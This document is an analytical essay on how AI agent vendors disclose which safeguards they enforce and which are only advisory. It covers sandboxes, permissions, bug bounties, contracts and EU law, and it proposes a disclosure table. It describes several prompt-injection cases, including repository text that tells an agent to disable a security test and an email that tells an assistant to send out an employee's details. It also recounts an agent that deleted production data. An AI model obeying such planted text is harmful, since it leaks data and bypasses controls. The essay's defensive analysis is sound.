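OpenAI's August 2026 guide for heads of security calls written instructions alone "a weak defense." It gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. Text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI wants the repository's own policies to block the unsafe changes, and the agent's permissions to let it propose a fix but not merge one. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but these controls stop the harm before the code goes live.

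One of the guide's core principles is that authorisation must "remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". A safeguard that depends on the model's cooperation cannot meet that standard. OpenAI also says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. A company following this advice would not use a system prompt to protect Marek's salary.

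OpenAI also warns that human approval covers less than people may think. In its example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. By then the agent has read the sensitive records, and it might disclose them by another route it is allowed to use. The company deploying the agent therefore has to limit what it reads as well as what it sends.

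In the guide, duties depend on who runs the agent. A company that runs an agent on its own infrastructure manages the agent's credentials, access controls and environment, while the provider supplies only the model's output. If the provider runs the agent, it usually secures the service and keeps customers separate from one another. The customer still decides who may use the agent, which data it may reach and when a person must approve an action. A platform that stores credentials has to protect them and enforce the access they give, but the customer has to check that this access is right.

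Under either arrangement, the customer decides whether Ines may see Marek's salary. Microsoft splits the work similarly with Copilot, which applies SharePoint's permissions but leaves the customer to correct them.

The guide blurs its own distinction once, when it describes "guardian agents" as "a helpful enforcement measure". These agents evaluate and authorise another agent's requests for access. Software can enforce their decisions, but if a model makes those decisions, the protection is only as good as the model's judgement. The guide indicates that instructions are weak, but OpenAI gives no failure rate for them, for guardian agents or for review models.

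### The limits around two coding agents

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines Codex, the company's coding agent, when it runs on a developer's computer. By default, its commands can't use the network and can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. Codex has to ask before exceeding these limits. In OpenAI's cloud version, the software removes any stored secrets before the agent starts work.

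These defaults would probably have interrupted the deletion at PocketOS. An agent could still have found the token if it was in the project folder, but Codex would have had to ask a person before sending a request to Railway, because that needs network access. To prevent the deletion, that person would still have had to realise what the command did.

OpenAI states the conditions on these limits fairly openly. If a customer turns on network access but not a separate filtering feature, commands can reach any outside address. The filter checks for public-looking addresses that lead to private machines, but OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" and says it does not remove the risk. Codex always asks for approval before a destructive call to a connected tool if the tool's maker has labeled it destructive, a condition that is easier to miss. Without that label, this rule would not apply, and the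 customer would depend on other approval settings.

Approval requests normally go to the user, but customers can also have a second model review them instead. The reviewer sees only actions that would have needed approval anyway. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run, but a mistaken approval could still let the agent act outside the sandbox.

OpenAI accepts that trade-off in its own work. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a configuration that turns on the reviewing model and requires Codex to stay in a sandbox. The company's network policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI thus follows its own advice by letting a model judge exceptions while keeping fixed limits around the agent.

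Anthropic's coding agent has a similar design. The company's *Introducing Claude Code* describes a sandbox that stops the agent from changing files outside its working folder. Internet traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that restricts which domains the agent can reach and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that software outside the sandbox also handles the agent's access to GitHub, the code-hosting service. This software attaches the login token only after checking that the agent is sending code to the right branch of the project. Because the token is kept outside the sandbox, the agent would not find it in a file, as the PocketOS agent did with its token.

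Anthropic overstates the protection when it claims that sandboxing "ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". A manipulated agent can still alter files in the working folder, including code that the developer may later run outside the sandbox. It can also send data to any domain that the proxy allows. Salesforce's list of trusted domains failed because the registration of one domain had lapsed. OpenAI's *AI agent link safety* says that allowing only well-known sites helps but is "not a complete solution".

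Anthropic is more careful in its security documentation for Claude Code, writing that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". A buyer who read only the announcement would expect more protection than the documentation describes. Still, the file and network limits do restrict what Claude Code can access.

Customers have to decide which outside tools Claude Code may connect to. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, and encourages customers to write their own connectors or use ones from providers they trust. One version of its security page says the list of allowed tool servers is part of the settings that engineers store with their code. Another says the project's file doesn't show every server a session can load, because plugins and settings elsewhere can add more. An administrator who had read only the first version could check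 the file and miss a server.

### A shared agent and a borrowed login

OpenAI's workspace agents are for office staff as well as programmers. A team builds an agent once and shares it in ChatGPT or in the messaging service Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, says that the data an agent can reach depends on the permissions in the connected system, the apps that administrators have enabled, and whose login the agent uses. In ChatGPT, the agent can use the login of the person asking, if the app supports it. In Slack, it generally uses a shared login or one that its builder set up, because Slack can't pause to authenticate each person.

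Suppose the payroll manager builds an agent to answer questions about payday, connects it to the personnel database with her own login, and adds it to a Slack channel. Ines asks it what Marek earns. The database returns the figure because the agent is using the payroll manager's login, which makes the agent a confused deputy. By default, a person has to approve anything the agent writes to another system, but not a request like this one, which only reads data.

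Administrators can prevent this by restricting who may publish agents with shared connections. They can also limit the values that an agent may pass to an app. OpenAI describes all these controls clearly but does not explain what a borrowed login means for confidential data. The overview, which is for security, legal and compliance staff, among others, does not mention prompt injection. It refers readers to a separate paper on connected apps for more detail.

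The announcement of Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents, uses much broader language. OpenAI (2026) writes that Frontier "makes sure AI coworkers operate within clear boundaries", that each agent has "explicit permissions and guardrails", and that security and governance are "built in". All of this may be true, and permissions are an enforced control if someone sets them properly. But the announcement mentions permissions and guardrails together without explaining which of them can stop an action. It also doesn't say what customers have to configure before they can use agents "confidently in sensitive and regulated environments".

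Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's technology get plainer warnings. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* begins by warning that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections available in its environment. The customer has to isolate that environment and keep credentials out of it. Storing a password in a secrets manager doesn't help if the software copies it into the environment, where the agent's code can read it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a free moderation service that "can help reduce the frequency" of unsafe content. The guide also tells developers to test their applications against hostile users and, where possible, to have a person review the output.

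| Product | Enforced outside the model | Advisory | Left to the customer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Sandbox, network access off by default | Optional reviewing model | Network access, permitted sites, whether to keep approvals | None in the documentation |
| Claude Code | File limits, network proxy | The model's resistance to planted instructions | Permitted folders, domains and tool servers | In system cards, for the model |
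| Workspace agents | Permissions of the login in use, limits on apps and actions | The model's own judgement | Whose login the agent uses, approval of writes | None in the overview |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Nothing by itself | The whole service | What to do with flagged text | None in the safety advice |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user's permissions, label policies | Filter for hostile emails | File permissions, labels and policies | Known only to Microsoft |

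Amazon's optional Bedrock Guardrails belong in the same category as the moderation service.

The rates in system cards, such as Anthropic's for injected instructions in a coding environment, help someone choose a model for Claude Code. A company can't tell from these rates how its agent will perform with its own tools and permissions.

### "Guardrails" and "block"

OpenAI calls instructions "guardrails", even though it also calls them a weak defence. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists instructions as one of an agent's three basic components and defines them as "explicit guidelines and guardrails defining how the agent behaves". A manager who read that definition could easily conclude that a written rule will restrain the agent, as Crane did at PocketOS.

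The word "block" causes a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page for the public, says that automated systems "continuously scan for and block prompt injection attempts in real time". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, says that AI firewalls, which try to sort an agent's incoming text into hostile and harmless, usually don't catch fully developed attacks.

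Their example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like an ordinary message about a company reorganisation, but claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authority to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Shadwell and Spânu compare detecting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI's own monitors may do better than the firewalls Shadwell and Spânu criticise, but OpenAI publishes no rate for either in these two documents.

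Shadwell and Spânu recommend treating an agent like a customer-service worker whom some callers will deceive. The employer gives the worker rules about refunds and also uses software to cap how much the worker can refund. ChatGPT has a comparable limit called Safe Url. When software detects that the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to an outsider, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. This can work even if the assistant doesn't notice the deception, but the software has to recognise the information.

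Shadwell and Spânu report that in most of the cases OpenAI knows about, attempts to extract information from a conversation fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on these refusals, which are an advisory safeguard, and backs them with a limit for when they fail. This design is reasonable, but a deployer who copied only the refusals would have the less dependable of the two safeguards.

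The public page and the technical article agree more than their wording suggests. The public page also tells users to give an agent access only to the data it needs, and acknowledges that its advice may not prevent every injection. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's head of security mentions systems to "detect and block" attacks but calls the problem "unsolved". The statements conflict only if a reader takes "block" to mean that nothing gets through. Buyers of security products are quite likely to read it that way, because a firewall that blocks an address normally blocks it every time.

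### What the reward programmes leave out

Many software companies pay outside researchers who report security faults. The rules of these bug bounty programmes show which failures a company will treat as faults. In March 2026, OpenAI added a programme for safety problems alongside its existing one for security (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme does not cover jailbreaks. Reports about users who gain access to data or functions "beyond authorized permissions" belong in the security programme.

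If a failed permission check in an OpenAI service let Ines see Marek's salary, OpenAI would want the report as a security fault. If she instead talked the model out of a refusal, that would be a jailbreak, which the new programme wouldn't normally pay for. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. Still, the general rule implies that OpenAI doesn't regard a refusal as a security boundary.

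The rules of OpenAI's original 2023 programme, as quoted by TechTarget, made problems with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they also had a verifiable effect on security. OpenAI's stated reason was that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs". A company can't patch a model's tendency the way it can patch a broken permission check.

The 2026 programme treats prompt injection differently. It accepts attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The threshold keeps out reports that OpenAI's staff can't reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that matter to customers. If an attack works one time in five and an attacker sends it to ten employees, the chance of at least one success is 89%, assuming the attempts are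 independent. OpenAI says on its public page about prompt injection that it rewards researchers who find new attack paths, but it doesn't mention the threshold there.

OpenAI accepts these reports in a safety programme, but that doesn't settle whether it considers the problems security vulnerabilities. It says the programme covers serious problems "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", and its staff may transfer a report from one programme to the other. Other vendors differ on what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft listed EchoLeak in the public register of flaws and fixed it, whereas ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour he had found was intended.

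OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but has sought them through a separate one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get the model to answer all five biological safety questions. OpenAI chose the participants, and a confidentiality agreement covered everything they found. There are good reasons to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, but the agreement also covers results that would help customers judge how well the model's refusals resist jailbreaks.

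### Warranties and liability

A vendor's contract shows what the vendor takes responsibility for if a safeguard fails. The May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement, which covers business customers, warrants that the services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". Otherwise, OpenAI provides them "as is" and does not guarantee that they will meet a customer's requirements or expectations.

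The exact wording of the documentation therefore matters. OpenAI documents that Codex's commands have no network access by default, so if the sandbox let them connect anyway, a customer could argue that it did not conform to the documentation. The moderation service is described only as one that "can help reduce the frequency" of unsafe content, so it could miss a harmful answer and still fit that description. A customer would probably find it even harder to rely on a phrase from a product announcement, which may not count as documentation.

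The same version limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. A company that had paid OpenAI £30,000 in that period could recover at most £30,000 for a leak that cost it £200,000. The cap has exceptions, including gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaches its security commitments, the customer can also claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but the cap still applies.

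The customer also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim related to an application the customer built. If Marek sued OpenAI because his employer's assistant had revealed his salary, the employer might have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees, and the cap does not apply to that obligation.

OpenAI has since revised the agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), an independent archive of companies' terms, recorded a version that took effect on 1 January 2026. When the archive captured the terms in July, OpenAI still refused to guarantee that its services would meet a customer's requirements (ConductAtlas, *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements*, 2026). ConductAtlas found clauses of this type on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 83%. Streaming services and email-marketing companies use similar language, so the clause is weak evidence that OpenAI doubts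 its safeguards in particular.

The newer terms about agents are more specific. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover what the company calls "dots and related agentic features". The customer decides what access and authority to give them, is responsible for their actions, and must set "appropriate limits" and provide oversight. Customers use connected apps at their own risk, and OpenAI says it neither develops nor verifies other companies' apps. These terms override the main agreement if the two conflict.

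Switching off a built-in safeguard can also have contractual consequences. OpenAI promises to cover certain customers if someone sues them because the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features. The promise doesn't cover leaked salaries. Still, it may give a customer a legal reason to keep a filter on, even though the filter can't enforce access restrictions.

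### Whether customers could have known

Vendors can fairly say they have disclosed that their safeguards can fail. OpenAI calls instructions a weak defence, Anthropic writes that no system is immune to attack, and Cursor described written rules as suggestions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, published *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which sets out practices for models, guardrails, harnesses and tools, and ends with unsolved problems. In the trade press, VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* told readers that even sophisticated defences can't offer deterministic guarantees.

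Many customers don't read such material, as Zhang and colleagues found among independent developers. But someone who configures Codex or Claude Code for a company can reasonably be expected to read the page on permissions. The vendors have disclosed enough for those readers to tell most enforced limits from advisory ones.

A sales director choosing an assistant for the department is likely to see something like the Frontier announcement, which describes security as already built in. OpenAI offers security teams the guide that calls instructions weak, and asks them to fill out a form before downloading it. A document for administrators explains that an agent in Slack may use its builder's login, but the person who connects the payroll database may be the payroll manager rather than an administrator. The contract makes the customer responsible for the agent's actions but doesn't explain which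 safeguards the customer can rely on.

So the complaint that vendors put their disclosures in the wrong place is stronger for people who buy or build assistants without specialist help than it is for engineers. Neither group can learn from these pages how often a product's filter or reviewing model makes a mistake.

Vendors can put a warning at the point where someone chooses to turn off a safeguard. To remove both the sandbox and the approvals from Codex, a user types a setting named "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox". Users can understand that name without reading the documentation, although the setting also has a shorter name, "yolo".

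## What a clear statement of enforced boundaries would contain

A blunt name for a setting warns anyone about to switch a safeguard off, but it doesn't help Ines's company compare two products or find out how often an active filter will miss something. That would require vendors to publish the same few facts about every safeguard they supply. European law already requires some information of this kind, though little of it concerns safeguards.

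### What European law requires

The current text of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document each model for businesses that intend to build it into their own systems, and to keep the documentation up to date (European Commission, *Article 53*). The documentation has to give those businesses "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Ines's company would probably qualify for this documentation if it operated in the EU and built its own assistant on a rented model, but not if it bought a finished product like Copilot.

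The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, licence, input formats and training data. No item mentions refusals, filters, failure rates or access control, so a vendor could complete the list without explaining that a system prompt is a poor way to protect confidential data such as salaries. The Act's general duty goes further because it covers the model's limitations, and a tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email is surely one. But the Act doesn't specify how much a vendor has to say about it. The Commission can amend the annex as the technology develops, so it could add safeguards to the list.

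Vendors may still protect their trade secrets. Those that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. This exemption is awkward because a company that downloads weights has the most use for the information, since it has to build most of its safeguards itself.

Vendors that sign the European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to answer requests for more information from businesses building on their models, normally within 14 days, if the business needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Ines's company could ask how often the model follows instructions planted in an email. Signatories also keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after a model's release, which could help establish what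 a vendor had disclosed before an incident.

The duty to inform has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the Act's timetable. Before the Act's latest amendments took effect, ComplexDiscovery reported that they would not delay the start of the AI Office's full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

The Act requires more for high-risk systems. A tool that ranks job applicants would be one, but an assistant that answers staff questions usually would not. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires such systems to come with instructions that give their tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the known circumstances that could change them. The instructions must also cover foreseeable misuse, human oversight, maintenance and any changes the vendor had already planned when it first assessed the system.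 This is much closer to what a deployer needs to know about a safeguard, although the article doesn't require a separate entry for each safeguard.

Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious enough risk, they must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Accurate instructions therefore matter to both sides, because a deployer that faithfully follows inaccurate ones can end up relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

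These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products already subject to certain EU product-safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

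The same regulation does name some built-in safeguards, in a passage about AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. It suggests measures to vendors, including refusal training, guardrails that screen prompts, and filters. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. European lawmakers thus accepted that an advisory safeguard may only reduce a risk. A vendor would need test results to demonstrate the reduction, but this passage doesn't require vendors to share those results with customers.

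### Two disputes over misleading statements

Courts and tribunals can also penalise a company for inaccurate statements. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but Air Canada didn't allow this and refused the refund.

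Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the bereavement travel page, according to Business Law Today. The airline also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", in a passage quoted by the law firm Lerners. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

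Air Canada was the deployer, and it could not shift responsibility to the software. The decision concerned a wrong statement to a consumer, so it doesn't settle who pays when an assistant discloses a salary. But it is still instructive for vendors that describe a product broadly in an announcement and put the limits in separate documentation, because a link to the correct information did not protect Air Canada.

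In October 2026, eight US states challenged OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT's safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. The suits, brought under consumer protection laws, accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults as well as harming children, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt others. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

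These are allegations, and they concern people using a chatbot at home, whereas a business that buys an assistant has a contract and is expected to make its own enquiries. But the dispute shows why calling a product "safe" is a problem. The word covers so many kinds of harm that a vendor can hardly prove the claim. A vendor could defend a published figure for the share of dangerous medical requests its model answered in a named test.

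OpenAI's 2025 business agreement warranted that its services would conform to their documentation, so every precise sentence in the documentation gives customers something to enforce. Customers therefore have good reason to ask for precision, but vendors' lawyers may advise publishing less, which helps explain why customers don't always get it.

### What customers want to know and what suppliers pass on

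For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people at 12 private organisations that make, sell or use language-model services. Three of the five researchers worked at ServiceNow, and the team began recruiting through its own professional contacts. The interviews were about trust in general, so they contain little on access control, but they show how information about a product gets lost between one company and the next.

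About two-thirds of the customer organisations distrusted the models or services on offer. Those in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals worried about privacy and wrong answers. A consultant at a supplier said some customers wanted to see a service "proven" before adopting it. Seven employees of customer organisations said they trusted suppliers to provide components whose limits were well understood and communicated.

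Suppliers did not always do this. One employee, P23, helped customers test early versions that were more likely to have faults. P23 thought that either the supplier or the customer should explain the limits to every tester, but said the supplier had no time during the sessions and trusted the customer to do it. P18, a product manager elsewhere in the chain, described the same habit, saying that people assume a problem belongs to someone after them and "the problem gets kicked down the line".

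Customers also misjudged what they had bought. One organisation wrongly distrusted a service because it did not know that a filter could catch some of the model's bad answers. This is the opposite of the errors at PocketOS and elsewhere, and it suggests that a clear statement could win a vendor some sales. P12, an AI researcher, said that some customers and product managers did not know that suppliers kept updating the models, so they never reconsidered how much to rely on them. Three developers who did know about the updates always distrusted the service because any update might make it worse.

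Many customers relied on reputation instead of facts about the product. Five product managers felt reassured because other organisations trusted the same service or supplier, or used similar services. Another, P48, said the company had come to trust its supplier without checking because they had worked together for a long time, and wondered whether it should "trust but verify". A company can hardly check everyone, since the supply chains in the study involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people.

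More disclosure won't necessarily fix this. Some supplier employees wanted to tell customers more about the models, but other teams resisted in order to protect trade secrets. Two participants said that such pressures could lead a supplier to give misleading signs of trustworthiness. Balayn and colleagues warn that a company can appear open while selecting information that flatters its product, and they suggest that policymakers require audits of suppliers' claims. A statement about safeguards therefore needs entries that a supplier must complete even when the answers reflect badly on its product.

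### Existing formats

Model cards and system cards already contain some of those entries. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss gives the rates at which users overrode a system message, and Anthropic's system cards report how often planted instructions succeed. These documents describe a model under test conditions, so Ines's company can't learn from them which filters are on in the product it bought, or whether its own administrator has to configure them.

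Cloud companies publish tables that typically show whether the company or the customer handles each security task, such as guarding the buildings, updating the operating system or managing user accounts. OpenAI's guide for heads of security divides the work on agents in much the same way, but in prose. A table like this makes it hard to assume that someone else is checking permissions, but it doesn't show how well any safeguard works.

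Research on the supply chain supports combining the two and adapting the result to its readers. *Centering Knowledge Along the Responsible LLM Supply Chain*, also based on interviews with 71 practitioners, sorts the knowledge they need by theme, nature and level of abstraction. Balayn and colleagues propose documentation that covers every component and the organisations behind it, with versions for different readers so that nobody has to absorb it all. Neither proposal distinguishes safeguards that depend on a model's judgement from those another system enforces, the distinction a deployer most needs.

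### A worked statement for an email assistant

The following illustrative statement is for Mailhand, an invented assistant that searches an employee's mailbox, drafts replies and sends them. All the figures are also invented.

| Safeguard | What it covers | Where it is applied | Can the model override it? | Tested failure rate | Default | Who configures it | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
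| Trained refusals | Requests for openly harmful text | Inside the model | Yes | Answered 3% of 2,000 harmful requests | On | Vendor | 14 days, with each new model |
| Standing instructions | Tone and topics to avoid | The model's input | Yes | Broken in 9% of 1,000 attempts | On | Vendor and customer | 14 days for the vendor's part |
| Injection filter | Instructions planted in incoming email | Before the email reaches the model | No, but the filter can misjudge | Missed 2% of attacks on the first try and 35% within 100 tries; blocked 0.4% of harmless email | On, blocking | Customer's administrator | Same day |
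| Mailbox permissions | Which mailboxes the assistant can search | Mail server | No | None in 6,000 tests across all folders | The user's own mailbox | Customer's administrator | 90 days |
| Link and image block | Data leaving through web addresses in an answer | Mail program | No | None in 3,000 tests | On, with no trusted sites | Customer's administrator | 90 days |
| Approval before sending | Email to anyone outside the company | Mail server | No, but a person can approve a bad message | Software: none in 3,000 tests. People's decisions: not tested | On | Customer's administrator | 90 days |
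| Delayed deletion | Email that the assistant deletes | Mail server | No | None in 3,000 tests | Recoverable for 30 days | Vendor | 90 days |

Below the table, the vendor would say what the product doesn't do. Mailhand does not check whether a mailbox's owner should have received what is in it. If the payroll manager sends the salary list to the whole sales team by mistake, Mailhand will find the list when Ines asks about pay.

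The fourth column needs more than a yes or no. The model can't switch off the injection filter, but a plain "no" would make this advisory safeguard look like an enforced boundary. The entry for approval also needs a qualification, because the server will hold every message but can't make anyone read it carefully.

The vendor has to report both the attacks the filter misses and the email it wrongly blocks. It also has to measure repeated attempts separately, because attempts tend to fail together, so a customer couldn't calculate the 35% from the 2%.

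How strongly a result of no failures supports a safeguard depends on how many tests the vendor ran. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n. So 6,000 tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly one in 2,000.

Where the vendor tested an enforced boundary matters more than how often. Microsoft's label fault appeared to affect only two folders, so a million tests on the inbox would have missed it. That is why the row on mailbox permissions mentions all folders. The vendor should also give the version and settings it tested, because a rate measured with the filter set to block doesn't apply to a customer who has set it to log.

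The last column covers planned changes, such as the updates that P12's customers didn't know about, but a customer also needs to hear when a safeguard has stopped working. The vendor could promise to name the safeguard and describe the failure plainly, for example "Mailhand can currently search mailboxes that your administrator has excluded". In its first alert about the label fault, Microsoft referred only to "improperly summarizing" emails.

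If Mailhand's vendor rented its model from another company, it would need help to fill in the first two rows, and in the EU it could request the information under Article 53. The company that sells the product should stay responsible for the whole table, because only it knows how the parts fit together. If Ines's company built its own assistant, it would have to write the table itself, and it should investigate any row it couldn't complete before giving the assistant access to the mail server.

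### Whether customers would read it

A better document might not change much. Most of the independent developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed rarely read their suppliers' formal documents, and even Tony Redmond, a specialist in Microsoft's controls, missed the notice about the label fault. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer although it linked to the correct rule.

Data on cloud accounts suggest that companies often fail to act on even specific warnings. Nearly all of Orca Security's alerts about fixable flaws in AI packages were still open. Some of those flaws may have posed no real danger, and a count of alerts at one moment is weak evidence of how quickly companies act. But the alerts had evidently not been enough to get most of the flaws fixed, even though an alert about a particular package is a far more direct prompt than a table in a vendor's documentation.

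Where information appears probably matters as much as its wording. The screen where customers created Railway tokens showed no warning about their scope. A line there saying that the token could delete production storage would have reached Crane when he needed it. Mailhand's vendor could likewise show the relevant row whenever an administrator changed a setting.

A statement can also protect customers who never read it. Redmond could test Microsoft's label control and call the result a fault because Microsoft had documented what the control should do. Security researchers, insurers and large customers' procurement teams can also test a product against a precise statement, and any fix they obtain reaches everyone on the platform. Vendors may also change a setting rather than publish it. ServiceNow acknowledged in writing that its open default for agents widened the attack surface, and it closed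 that default for new installations, though it may have decided to do so before making the acknowledgement.

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that gave some deployers a clear statement and others the usual documentation, and then compared their settings. The evidence suggests that disclosure will help specialists directly and most other people only through those specialists.

### Safe defaults and narrow permissions

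The main alternative is to make products safe for people who don't read the documentation. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions now protects customers who have never heard of PocketOS, and Salesforce's trusted-address list applied to every Agentforce customer at once. Defaults also help because many customers never set up an optional filter.

Defaults also have limits. A vendor can decide that an assistant starts with access only to the user's own mailbox, but it can't decide who in the company should see Marek's salary. Customers will also relax strict settings that get in the way of their work. If approving every message takes too long, an administrator at Ines's company may turn approval off for the whole sales team. The administrator will then need to know which of the remaining safeguards can stop a bad message, and in Mailhand's case none of the enforced ones would.

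Vendors can also change a default. Cursor moved from requiring approval for every command to a mode that partly relies on a classifier, and ServiceNow began turning on some agents automatically when customers upgraded. A customer who relied on the earlier default would have been less protected without having done anything. Even when defaults are safe, vendors therefore need to state what they are and tell customers when they change.

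If a vendor had money for only defaults or disclosure, defaults would be the better choice wherever customers' needs are much the same. For example, hardly any company wants an assistant to delete email with no way to recover it. Disclosure matters more where the right setting depends on the customer, as with access to shared mailboxes. A default can only be cautious there, and someone at the company has to choose the right setting.

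### Detail that could help attackers

Vendors sometimes object that a precise statement would also inform attackers. A criminal who sees a table showing that a filter misses 2% of attacks, and 35% within 100 tries, learns that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. A list of what each safeguard covers also shows what it leaves out.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is weakest for enforced boundaries. Knowing that a mail server checks permissions doesn't help anyone pass the check. For advisory safeguards, an attacker can usually buy the same product and test it privately for as long as necessary, while most customers have neither the time nor the skill to do so. Secrecy therefore tends to keep more information from customers than from attackers. Anthropic already publishes success rates for prompt injection.

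Some details should stay private. A working attack, the exact threshold at which a filter blocks, or the examples used to train it would save an attacker effort, and customers don't need them to configure the product. OpenAI could keep successful biology jailbreaks confidential and still publish how many participants found one. A vendor that has just discovered a fault may also need to fix it before describing it, as long as it doesn't leave customers uninformed for months.

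Salesforce's list of trusted domains is a harder case. Publishing it prominently might have led a criminal to the lapsed domain before Noma's researchers bought it, though it might equally have led a customer or another researcher there sooner. Keeping the list secret was not a reliable defence, since a browser has to receive such a list to apply it, and anyone using the product can inspect what the browser receives.
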